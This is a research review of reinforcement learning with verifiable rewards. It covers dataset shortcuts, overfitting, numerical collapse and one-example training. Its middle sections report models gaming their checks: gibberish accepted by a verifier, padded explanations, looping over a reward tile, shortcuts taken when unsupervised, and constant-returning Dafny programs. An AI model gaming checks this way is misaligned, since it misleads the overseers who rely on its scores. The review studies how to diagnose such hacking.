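### Training on data without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues checked eight theory-of-mind collections for shortcuts. They asked a language model to propose simple rules, turned each rule into a short program, and flagged a collection if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the right answer. The four collections that failed were ToMi and the three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on. In ExploreToM, for example, many questions ask which room something is in when the story mentions only one, and two simple rules answer 87% of the collection.

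Training on ExploreToM gave the same result as before. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 62% to 94% on ExploreToM and fell from 44% to 35% on Hi-ToM. Fine-tuning on the answers had almost the same effect, so reinforcement learning was not the cause.

OpenToM passed the check, and two passes of reinforcement learning on it improved accuracy more broadly, from 46% to 89% on OpenToM itself, from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM, and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a collection of conversations that also passed the check. Fine-tuning on OpenToM answers instead lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. The researchers then made small edits to OpenToM stories that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On the edited stories, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 83% to 66% for the fine-tuned model.

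This was the same base model that Sarangi and Salam used, so their title is too strong. The lack of transfer they found came at least partly from the training data. But the gain on ToMATO is only 3 points, and ExploreToM is prone to shortcut solutions, so there is still little evidence that the model acquired a general theory of mind.

Shortcuts also complicate comparisons between training methods. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a short if-then rule before answering, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". This beat free-form reasoning by 7 points on average over four benchmarks. All the test items were unseen, but they came from the same benchmarks used in training. Averaged over five model sizes, the gain was about 12 points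 on Hi-ToM and 11 on ToMi, both of which have known shortcuts, but only 4 on BigToM and 2 on OpenToM. BigToM scores were already high, which left less room to improve. The reward doesn't check whether a rule makes sense, so the models may have learned to reason better or to find shortcuts faster.

### Which held-out set detects what

A model can fit its individual training problems, learn the patterns of a dataset, or learn a general skill. The distinction comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes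 changed corners.

| What the model has fitted | Training problems | Unseen problems, same source | Unseen problems, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular problems | better | no better | no better |
| Regularities of a dataset | better | better | no better, or worse |
| A general skill | better | better | better |

Unseen problems from the same source therefore show only whether a model memorized particular problems. Harder problems may not help if the same generator writes them, as the fourth-order questions showed. Testing whether the model learned the dataset's patterns requires problems from another source, and even these can mislead. The two sources may share a shortcut, or the second may require an extra ability that the model lacks, which would hide a real improvement. Editing the original problems to break a suspected pattern while keeping their format avoids both difficulties,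 but it only tests for patterns that researchers already suspect.

### Correct counts and wrong sequences

When the generator can produce the full solution, an experimenter can check the method as well as the answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes on two such tasks. One was to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. The other was to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, which is the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting entries. Every problem had exactly one best solution, and the test problems differed in length from the training problems.

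The reward checked only the count, such as the number of activities chosen. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each test problem and took the most common answer. In scheduling, training raised the share of problems with a correct count from 24% to 68%, and with a correct full schedule from nearly zero to 34%, which looks like real progress. On subsequence problems, the trained model got the length right 58% of the time but the sequence itself about 8% of the time. It also stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates. When the reward included a small bonus for keeping the reasoning, nearly every response contained Python code that the model never worked through.

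Alam and Rastogi conclude that training reinforced heuristics for estimating the length. As further evidence, they predicted the models' answers from simple features of the list, such as how often it rises from one number to the next. The features explained 74% to 87% of the variation in the trained models' answers and none in the untrained model's. But the same features, which include several approximate solutions, probably also predict the correct lengths, so they might explain just as much of the variation in answers from a model with a sound method. The mismatch between lengths and sequences is more convincing, although training didn't reward the model for getting the sequence right.

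Rewarding the exact sequence raised sequence accuracy to 42% on subsequences and 72% on scheduling, but the written method was still unreliable. The standard way to solve the scheduling problem is to sort activities by finishing time. The models often began with a "sorted" list, but only about 2% of responses had it in the right order, so the final schedule must usually have come from some other process.

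### Causal reasoning

RLVR transferred better in an experiment with fewer opportunities for shortcuts. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models a randomly generated network of 10 yes-or-no variables, with the probabilities linking them, and asked for another probability to two decimal places. A random guess would be close enough about 3% of the time. Each question was about what follows from observing a variable (association), what follows from setting it (intervention), or what would have happened had it been different (counterfactual). The test networks never appeared in training.

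Models with at least 7 billion parameters showed signs of learning a general skill from RLVR. When trained on one type of question, they did better on the other types than models fine-tuned on the answers. They also did better on new association and intervention questions of the type they had trained on, especially those involving many variables. Their working improved too. They more often summed out variables one or two at a time, and another language model found fewer errors in their derivations.

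There were two exceptions. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model rarely reasoned correctly, and after RLVR it abandoned its reasoning and stated a number. On counterfactual questions, no model attempted the standard method before or after training, and fine-tuning did better than RLVR when training and test questions were both of this type. RLVR seems to improve a method the model can already sometimes carry out. When every attempt fails, guessing earns at least as much reward.

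The comparison also favours RLVR because the fine-tuned models answered without writing out their reasoning. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step beat its fine-tuned version on association and intervention questions. Much of RLVR's advantage may therefore come from written reasoning, which the larger models could already do.

### An artifact that training did not exploit

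A model doesn't always use a regularity in its training data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) audited GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice problems. For each problem, its makers removed a passage from a real document and had a language model write wrong alternatives, so the right option is always the original text. A model could learn to recognize the original text and ignore the question.

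The clue was weak. A classifier using only surface statistics distinguished right options from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. On programming problems, most wrong options seem to be the right code with one small change, so the two have almost the same style.

Xin then trained one model on the original problems and another on a version with every option reworded. If the first model had learned the clue, putting an original wrong option back among reworded ones should have misled it more than the second model. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points and the second model's by 2.7, so there was no sign that the first model had learned the clue.

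This is weak evidence that the clue is harmless. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run per version, and both models scored around the 25% expected from guessing. With 900 test questions, each drop has a standard error of up to about 2 points. The test may also have been unable to detect a preference for original documents, because a language model had also written the restored wrong option, so a model with that preference would have no obvious reason to choose it.

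The result is still plausible, because a model would gain little reward by following the clue. It would be right only slightly more often than by guessing, whereas a single rule is enough to answer 95% of the questions in Hi-ToM.

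## Telling overfitting from reward hacking and numerical collapse

The shortcuts in theory-of-mind data lead to right answers, but a model can also earn reward for wrong answers if the check that grades them is flawed. This is reward hacking, and it looks the same as overfitting when only two measurements are plotted, because training reward rises while accuracy on a reliable held-out test does not. Held-out accuracy can also fall through numerical collapse, when numerical errors make training unstable. More training problems might cure overfitting, but they would do little to fix a flawed check or numerical instability.

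### Splitting the gap in two

Let V be the average score that the check gives, and T the share of responses that are actually correct. A training run reports V on the training problems, while the developer wants to know T on unseen ones. The difference splits into two parts if we add and subtract V(test), the check's score on held-out problems from the same source:

V(train) − T(test) = [V(train) − V(test)] + [V(test) − T(test)]

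The first bracket compares scores on two sets of problems under the same check. This measures overfitting, so we can call it the overfitting gap. The second bracket, which we can call the checking gap, measures flaws in the check by comparing two ways of scoring the same responses.

Suppose two runs both end with a training reward of 0.90 and a true held-out accuracy of 0.55.

| | V(train) | V(test) | T(test) | Overfitting gap | Checking gap |
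|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Run B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

In run A, the model does well on its training problems but not on others, while in run B it has learned a trick that passes the check even on unseen problems. Only V(test) differs between the two runs, and it is very easy to measure. T(test) is harder to measure because it needs a better judge than the check, such as a person, a stronger model or a more thorough set of tests.

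The checking gap is also easier to measure precisely. With 500 training and 500 held-out problems and scores near 50%, the overfitting gap has a standard error of about 3 points, because the two sets contain different problems. The checking gap compares two scores for the same responses, so its standard error is smaller. It is about 1 point if the check wrongly accepts 5% of 500 responses and makes no other errors.

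An unsound checker can still have a checking gap near zero, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers for mathematics. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones, such as 45° when the stored answer was π/4. At a true accuracy of 60%, these rejections alone would put V(test) about 8 points below T(test), and a hack that added 8 points to V(test) would bring the gap back to zero. Counting the two kinds of error separately is safer.

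Some exploits are counted in the wrong bracket. If the stored answer to a training problem is wrong and the model learns to give it, V(train) rises but V(test) doesn't, so a flaw in the check looks like overfitting. Also judging a sample of responses to the training problems would reveal this, because V(train) would exceed T(train). The training problems may be harder or easier than the held-out ones from the start, so the change in each gap during training is more informative than the gap's size. A dataset shortcut doesn't show up in either gap, because it also gives right answers on unseen problems from the same source.

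### Gibberish that a verifier accepted

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the false rejections by having a small language model recheck every answer that the rules had rejected. They used several such verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset, including a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for the job. On a fixed set of answers, this model accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its acceptances were also more often correct.

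Training reward under the fine-tuned verifier surged at around step 450. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, grade responses to 1,000 training problems. Its grades agreed closely with human ones in a separate test. Accuracy as graded by GPT-4o did not rise with the training reward, and it later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long stretch of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both.

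This evidence rules out overfitting as the cause of the surge, even though it involves no held-out problems. An overfitted model would have answered its training problems correctly, and GPT-4o's judgments would have matched the verifier's.

The hacking was less visible in exam scores. The best checkpoint of the hacked run averaged 55.6% over six exams, compared with 55.0% for a run that used rules alone and 57.3% for one that used the verifier without fine-tuning. Because these are the best scores from each run, they leave out the later collapse. The harm was clearer on another mathematics collection, Skywork-OR1, where the hacked run scored 55.5% and the run with rules alone scored 58.7%.

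A flaw in a verifier leads to reward hacking only if the model being trained finds it. The version without fine-tuning accepted empty or meaningless symbols in 24% of the researchers' attacks, yet its training run showed no sign of hacking. The researchers suspect that the model being trained was too weak to discover the trick, so a stronger one might have exploited the same verifier. A third verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted nearly all the attacks, and its scores during training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

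### Padding explanations to please a check

GPT-4o can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true score a program can compute. The model explains why an access policy allows or blocks a request by naming the features that mattered. Each request has ten features, with 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward is highest when the explanation names those features and no others.

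The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with a flawed check that tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize extra ones. By the end of the two runs, the model named an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features. One explanation listed eight when three would have been enough.

On 96 held-out cases, the flawed check gave a score of 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, so the checking gap was 0.273. The fall in true reward is only a little over two standard errors if both scores are about equally precise. The comparison with the control is more convincing, since the same model reached 0.871 when it trained on the exact reward. The flawed check also reduced true reward by varying amounts in all 10 of the researchers' repeat runs, which used other models and software.

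A large checking gap can occur without hacking. Another check in the experiment scored only whether the model stated the right decision, not its explanations. Its score reached 1.000 almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it started. The check's score was about as far above the true reward as in the padding runs, but the model hadn't exploited anything. Hacking shows up as a gap that widens during training, along with a change in behaviour that explains it.

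### Three scores from the same run

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on small grid games from an older suite for AI safety research and logged training reward, validation reward and a hidden score separately. The hidden score measures what the designer wanted, and in some of the games it differs from the visible reward.

In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their training and validation rewards both converged to about 22 points, while the hidden score ended near 0. An agent that completes laps can score about 50. The overfitting gap was about zero and the checking gap was about 22 points. However, the validation games seem to use the same track as the training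 games, so there was little room for an overfitting gap.

In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut always lowers the agent's hidden score, but it lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 visible points and 10 hidden ones. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although the researchers had to stop training before it fully converged. The larger model did better on both scores, but the gap between them was about 15 points at both sizes. The untrained models scored near the minimum on everything and had no such gap, so training produced it.

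### A program-verification run with both problems

The Dafny run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* is harder to classify. It used 618 training problems and 265 validation problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny proved that it met its specification, and 0.1 if it only compiled.

| Step | Passes | Training reward | Validation reward | Overfitting gap |
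|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not reported | 0.022 | not reported |
| 430 | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.21 |

Validation reward peaked at step 430. Over the next 70 steps, less than two passes, the overfitting gap grew from almost nothing to 0.21.

Part of this change may be noise. The model wrote one program per validation problem, so each validation score has a standard error of about 3 points. The fall from the peak is 4 points, or about 11 problems, which is roughly one standard error of the difference between two independent scores. The peak was also the best of about 100 evaluations, so chance probably raised it. Training reward may be noisier, because each step used only 16 problems. If the reward figures come from single steps, their standard errors are between 4 and 12 points, depending on how often the eight attempts at a problem succeed or fail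 together.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also notes that validation reward was below training reward on average over the run, so some overfitting is likely. But the results don't show that performance on unseen problems had begun to fall.

The size of the gap between passing the check and solving the problem is unknown. Dafny's proofs are reliable, and the reward function blocked obvious cheating, such as changing the specification or switching verification off, but the specifications had flaws. The specification for one problem, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model could call it.

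These examples come from the only five validation problems whose outputs the run logged. The logs show that the model passed some unseen problems without solving the intended task, and that its outputs for these five became short and repetitive. We can't tell from them how much of the final 0.539 was genuine, or whether exploits became more common after step 430.

Weak specifications probably occur in both the training and the validation problems. If so, returning constants or calling ready-made functions would raise both rewards, with little effect on the overfitting gap. Hacking could then explain much of the early rise from 0.022, while overfitting explains the later divergence between the two rewards.

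A later filtering step in the project gives a rough idea of how common the flaws were. A language model rated each problem's difficulty, how faithful its specification was and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 196 of 677 problems from the same source passed. The filter also removed problems for being too easy, so the other 71% didn't all have bad specifications.

The checking gap could be measured directly, because the problems come from APPS, a programming collection that includes ordinary test cases. Running the final checkpoint's 265 programs on those tests would give a fair estimate of T(test).

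The project's next run used filtered problems from a wider set of sources, and it failed differently. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120 and then fell to 0.097 by step 150. On 230 held-out problems, that fall is more than four standard errors. Training reward fell at the same time, from 0.197 to 0.090. Overfitting can't explain this, because the model also got worse at its training problems. The model may have stopped following the structured output format that the new prompt required. The optimization may also have broken down.

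### How the arithmetic of training breaks down

An RLVR system usually generates rollouts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and computes updates with a separate training framework, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights, and with exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two probabilities can differ greatly. For some tokens, the inference engine gave a probability of 1 and the training framework gave 0.

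Rounding causes much of the mismatch. Models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders. The order can even change with the number of responses a program processes at once.

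Small numerical differences between the sampling software and the training software can change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a solution to an AIME problem. After "The problem states", the sampling software continued with "that", while the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In one of the paper's experiments, the average difference between the two programs was small, but the largest differences in log-probability were about 1, so one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

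The training framework updates one version of the model using responses that a slightly different version wrote. Li and Liu (2025) distinguish two kinds of harm from this mismatch: bias, which pushes the weights in the wrong direction, and variance, which makes the updates so noisy that learning stalls. If the gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, suddenly grow to many times their normal size, they can ruin the weights within a few steps. The model then writes degenerate text, such as endless repetition. Its training reward usually falls too, because such text rarely contains a correct answer.

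Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four runs that failed in this way. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO to solve problems using software tools. Learning was stable at first, but then the gradients exploded, and the usual fixes didn't help. Old rollouts and the clipping rule are often suspected in such failures, but runs that made only one update per batch of fresh rollouts also failed, so the researchers suspected the mismatch. They have since revised their article to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

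The 2026 mismatch paper tests this directly. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training software's probabilities exactly. The paper compares two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter model on the DAPO problems, one using vLLM and the other VeXact, with everything else the same. Both runs used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes a single update from each batch.

| Sampling software | Training reward | Validation reward on AIME 2024 |
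|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, highest reported | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. Since both runs used the same problems, repetition alone can't explain the difference.

Gradients don't always spike before the reward falls. When the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, training reward under one common vLLM setup fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps. The gradient spiked only later, and two standard estimates of KL divergence looked normal throughout the early decline. The reward partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665. With VeXact, training reward stayed at around 0.93.

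Another experiment followed individual tokens through the first 10 updates of a GSM8K run. With vLLM, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

Some remedies are less demanding than replacing the sampler. Yao and colleagues multiply each token's contribution to the update by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the sampling software. If the training software gives a token 2% and the sampling software gave it 4%, its contribution is halved. They also cap this weight so that no token can dominate the update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper on the same method, reports better training results in BF16. In the VeXact experiments, this correction nearly removed the damage when the researchers also discarded responses with too much total mismatch.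 Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than BF16, has helped other groups.

Degenerate text can have causes other than faulty sampling software. Çağatan and Zhao produced it by giving the model too large an entropy bonus. A coefficient of 0.01 made no difference to the exploits, but at 0.1 the model wrote incoherent text and its reward swung around large negative values. In Huang and colleagues' run, gibberish was the exploit and earned a high reward. Gibberish therefore points to a flaw in the reward check if it scores well, and to a breakdown in training if it scores badly.

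### Why did the 45-pass run collapse?

The 45-pass run on the DAPO problems also ended with exploding gradients. The gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, stayed manageable for about 600 steps, then grew rapidly past 50, and training collapsed near step 750. Accuracy on AIME had begun to decline hundreds of steps before the collapse, so the collapse can't have caused that decline.

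Mismatch could have contributed to the decline without a gradient spike, as the GRPO experiment with vLLM shows. But training reward fell in that experiment, while it kept rising in the 45-pass run, so overfitting or a general drift away from the base model better explains the earlier decline.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that over-optimization caused the final collapse. They cite several studies of mismatch as examples of the same instability, but they report no measurements of mismatch in their own run.

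The VeXact comparison is the best evidence for a numerical cause. It used the same 17,000 problems, and the researchers prevented a collapse by changing only the sampling software. However, they used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The two programs can choose different parts, which adds to the mismatch. The model also wrote up to 20,480 tokens per response, ten times the limit in the 45-pass run. That run may have had less mismatch because it used an ordinary dense model and shorter responses, but mismatch also destabilized the dense 1.7-billion-parameter model.

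The timing also differs slightly. In the GRPO experiment, training reward fell before the gradients spiked, but in the 45-pass run it was still rising after step 700, about 100 steps after the gradients started to grow.

Zeng and colleagues' remedy, RLoop, kept the gradient norm below 0.3. They attribute this to its regular return to the original weights, which stops the model from drifting into an unstable region. That is plausible, but it leaves the cause of the instability unexplained. Each phase of RLoop lasted only 200 steps, while the ordinary run was stable for 600, so no phase was long enough to reach the point where the ordinary run failed, whatever the cause. RLoop does show that repetition needn't destabilize training if the weights are reset along the way.

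The two explanations may be compatible. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that gradient noise and mismatch increase together as training goes on. The later version, *Beyond Precision* (2026), concludes that mismatch depends on how the model changes during training and isn't a fixed property of the software. A sudden rise in average response length was an early sign of instability. Making the updates smaller at that point stabilized training and kept the mismatch low.

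Repetition could make this worse, because solved problems drop out of the updates, which makes the updates noisier. Noisier updates could move the model into a state where rounding differences matter more. This is a conjecture, and DAPO's dynamic sampling should weaken any such effect.

A numerical cause seems more likely than over-optimization alone, because researchers have produced and prevented similar collapses by changing only the sampling software. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, call mismatch one vital cause of collapse, so there may be others. We can't say how much mismatch contributed to the collapse of the 45-pass run without measurements from that run.

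If the checkpoint from step 600 still exists, an experimenter could resume training from it in three ways, each for about 150 steps:

- with the same problems and the same software;
- with fresh problems and the same software;
- with the same problems and a sampler that has no mismatch.

If only fresh problems prevent the collapse, repetition was the main cause. If only the matched sampler prevents it, the cause was numerical. If either change alone prevents it, repetition and mismatch probably acted together. The experimenter would need to restore the optimizer's internal state along with the weights, and repeat each version with several random seeds because the collapse may occur at a different step in each run.

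Future runs could record the mismatch as they go. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, describes a setting that logs it without changing the updates. One of the measures is the effective sample size, the share of responses that still count once each has a weight w to correct for the mismatch:

effective sample size = 1 / average of (w / average w)²

If all the weights are equal, this is 1. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, it is 0.085, so the batch of 100 is equivalent to fewer than 9 equally weighted responses.

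### Signs and confirming experiments

The table describes each failure separately, but real runs can combine them, as the Dafny run may have done. "Held-out" here means unseen problems from the same source as the training set.

| | Overfitting | Reward hacking | Numerical collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, sometimes in a sudden surge | Usually falls, sometimes to near zero |
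| Check's score on held-out problems | Level or falling | Usually rises with training reward | Falls |
| True correctness on held-out problems | Level or falling | Level or falling | Falls |
| True correctness on training problems | Rises | Level or falling | Falls |
| Responses | Usually coherent | Padding, constant answers or gibberish that scores well | Degenerate text that scores badly, sometimes after a surge in length |
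| Gradients | No characteristic change | No characteristic change | Often explode, sometimes after reward has begun to fall |
| Confirming experiment | Train for the same number of updates on many more distinct problems and see whether the overfitting gap shrinks | Rescore saved responses with a better judge, then repair the check and train again | Resume from a checkpoint before the failure with a sampler that matches the training software |

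## Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on one problem over and over raised accuracy on unseen problems almost as much as training on 1,209 problems did, although this setup should overfit the most if repeating problems causes overfitting. Accuracy on unseen problems kept rising after the model had learned to solve the training problem nearly every time.

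### A problem with a slightly wrong answer

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the main training problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail varies jointly as the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the velocity when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

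The relation is P = kAV³. The first set of figures gives 4 = k × 2 × 512, so k = 1/256. The second gives V³ = 32 × 256/4 = 2,048, so V is 12.70. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

Before training, the model usually reached the cube root of 2,048 correctly but gave varying values for it. Of 128 attempts, 58% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6% in 12.8. To earn full reward, the model therefore had to learn to end a correct calculation with 12.8, which the calculation doesn't give, so it had to memorize an answer for the last step only.

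The researchers found the problem by first training the model for 500 steps on 1,209 problems sampled at random from the DeepScaleR collection. They recorded the model's success rate on each problem in each pass and ranked the problems by how much the rate varied, and the wind problem came first. Wang and colleagues don't present the method as a way to save computing, since finding the problem already took a run on all 1,209.

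Each training step used a batch of 128 problems with 8 responses to each, so the batch consisted of 128 copies of the wind problem, and the model generated 1,024 responses to it per step. According to Wang's conference slides for the paper, the training software needs at least one problem for each processor.

### How close one problem comes to 1,209

Training on one problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to about 74%. The wind problem gave 72.8%, 74.0% or 74.8%, depending on the run and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The paper's headline figure of 73.6% comes from training on a different single problem, which involves finding the coefficient m for which the line mx + y − 1 = 0 cuts a chord of length 4 from a given circle. Training on all 1,209 problems also gave 73.6%. Each score is based on one answer to each of the 500 questions and has a standard error of about 2 points, so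 the differences among the trained models are too small to be meaningful.

The starting figure is a little too low. The training software saves models in 32 bits, while the published base model uses 16. The untrained model scored 39.6% when the researchers saved it in 32 bits. The trained models were saved the same way, so 39.6% is the fairer baseline and the gain is about 34 points. Much of that gain comes from correcting the format of the model's answers, and Wang and colleagues attribute only 8.6 points to anything else.

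The wind and circle problems were also the best of the 14 that the researchers tried one at a time. The table gives each run's best MATH-500 score and the step at which it occurred.

| Training problems | Best MATH-500 score | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 from MATH | 75.4 | 1,160 |
| 1,209 from DeepScaleR | 75.2 | 1,160 |
| Circle and chord | 74.4 | 1,940 |
| Wind on a sail | 74.0 | 1,860 |
| Common divisors of 9,240 and 13,860 | 70.6 | 220 |
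| Sum of three listed integers whose product is 80 | 65.6 | 80 |
| A geometry problem with a wrong stored answer | 54.0 | 100 |
| A counting problem too hard for the model | 45.0 | 240 |

Training on a typical single problem helps a lot. The median accuracy over the 14 problems was 67%, about 8 points below the run on the full set of 1,209 problems.

The topic of the training problem mattered little. Training on a number-theory problem about remainders gave 66% on the number-theory questions in MATH-500, while training on a precalculus problem gave 82%. This suggests the model wasn't learning mathematical content from its one problem. The length of the reasoning seems to matter more. Training on the full wind problem gave an average of 35.0% over six mathematics exams, compared with 30.0% for a version cut down to "calculate the cube root of 2,048".

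### Gains after saturation

Training accuracy on the wind and circle problems saturated before step 100, but average accuracy on the six exams kept rising. It rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 in the wind run and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in the circle run. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

In the wind run, most of the improvement came before saturation:

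| Step | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 70.4 |
| 1,300 | 72.2 |
| 1,860 | 74.0 |

About 34 of the 38 points came in the first 60 steps, and the next 1,800 steps added 4. The six-exam average also gained most of its points early, about 14 of 17 by step 100.

The circle run's larger gain of 9.9 points is harder to interpret. The average ended at 35.7%, so it was about 26% at step 500. That is lower than the wind run's 32% at step 100, and lower than the roughly 29% that this model reaches from format correction alone. Part of the gain may therefore be early learning that the wind run had finished much earlier. The comparison also starts hundreds of steps after saturation, so the gain could include recovery from a dip.

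Strange responses to the training problem appeared after about 1,400 steps in the wind run and 1,800 in the circle run. At 1,024 rollouts per step, that is about 1.4 and 1.8 million attempts at one problem. By step 1,860, the model answered the wind problem with the correct calculation mixed into long stretches of gibberish in several languages. The same checkpoint scored 74% on MATH-500, and its exam responses were still readable. On one cubic equation, it tried the rational root theorem, which it hadn't used at step 1,300.

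Wang and colleagues call the gibberish overfitting, but the term here describes worsening text in the responses to one problem, not a gap between two accuracy curves. Training accuracy had no room left to rise, and exam accuracy had not fallen. The training objective probably explains the gibberish. The reward for correctness depends only on the final answer, so gibberish that ends in 12.8 earns it in full, and an entropy bonus adds a small reward for unpredictable token choices. It is less clear why the gibberish stayed confined to the training problem.

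Words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" became more frequent in exam responses late in training, after about step 1,250, while in the run on 1,209 problems they became slightly less frequent. Counting these words doesn't measure whether the checking helped.

### The run on 1,209 problems

With 128 problems per step, a pass over 1,209 problems takes 9.4 steps. The run lasted 2,000 steps, or about 212 passes, and training accuracy had not saturated by the end. Exam accuracy did not improve significantly after step 1,000 (about 106 passes), and it began to drop while training accuracy was still rising. This is the usual overfitting pattern, but it appeared late and was mild. The six-exam average peaked at step 1,560, after about 165 passes.

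By step 2,000, the model had attempted each problem about 1,700 times in the 1,209-problem run, and the wind problem 2 million times in the single-problem run. The single-problem run did not do far worse, which suggests that overfitting doesn't simply grow with the number of times a problem is used. In the reuse-factor experiment, the model overfit at 100 uses per problem, but the single-problem run reached its best checkpoint after 197,000 uses of one problem.

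One possible reason is that a problem has little effect on training once the model has solved it. The wind problem is easy for this model, apart from the last digit, and it drops out of most updates within 100 steps. A set of 1,209 problems always contains some that the model can't reason through and gets right only occasionally. Lucky answers to these problems keep receiving large advantages. If this is right, the unsolved problems cause the harm, and repeating the solved ones is nearly harmless. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experimenter could remove the unsolved problems at step 1,000 and continue the run.

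Held-out accuracy stalled after about 8 passes in the 45-pass run and 5 in the run by Chen and colleagues, but after about 106 here. The number of steps before the stall varies just as widely. The runs differ in model size, problems and objective, so no single number of passes is likely to predict when accuracy will stall.

Training on the larger set of 1,209 problems lowered accuracy on a test outside mathematics, the multiple-choice science exam ARC-Easy, from 48.0% to 42.2%. Training on the wind problem raised it to 52.0%, and training on the circle problem raised it to 55.8%. The exam has about 2,400 questions, so these differences are much larger than the noise from the choice of questions. However, training on 7,500 MATH problems raised accuracy to 51.6%, so a large prompt set doesn't always lower it.

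### Reporting the best checkpoint

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, up to 100 per run, and reported the one with the highest average on the six exams. For some comparisons, including the table of single problems, they chose the best checkpoint for each exam separately. They therefore used the same exams to select the model and to test it, as happened with AIME in the 45-pass run.

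If accuracy were flat after step 100 and each checkpoint's score varied independently by about 1 point, the best of the 73 checkpoints up to step 1,540 would score about 2.4 points above the true level. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Three of the six exams have only 30 or 40 questions, which adds more noise. Selecting the best checkpoint could therefore account for a good part of the wind run's 3.4-point gain, but the circle run's 9.9-point gain is too large to explain this way.

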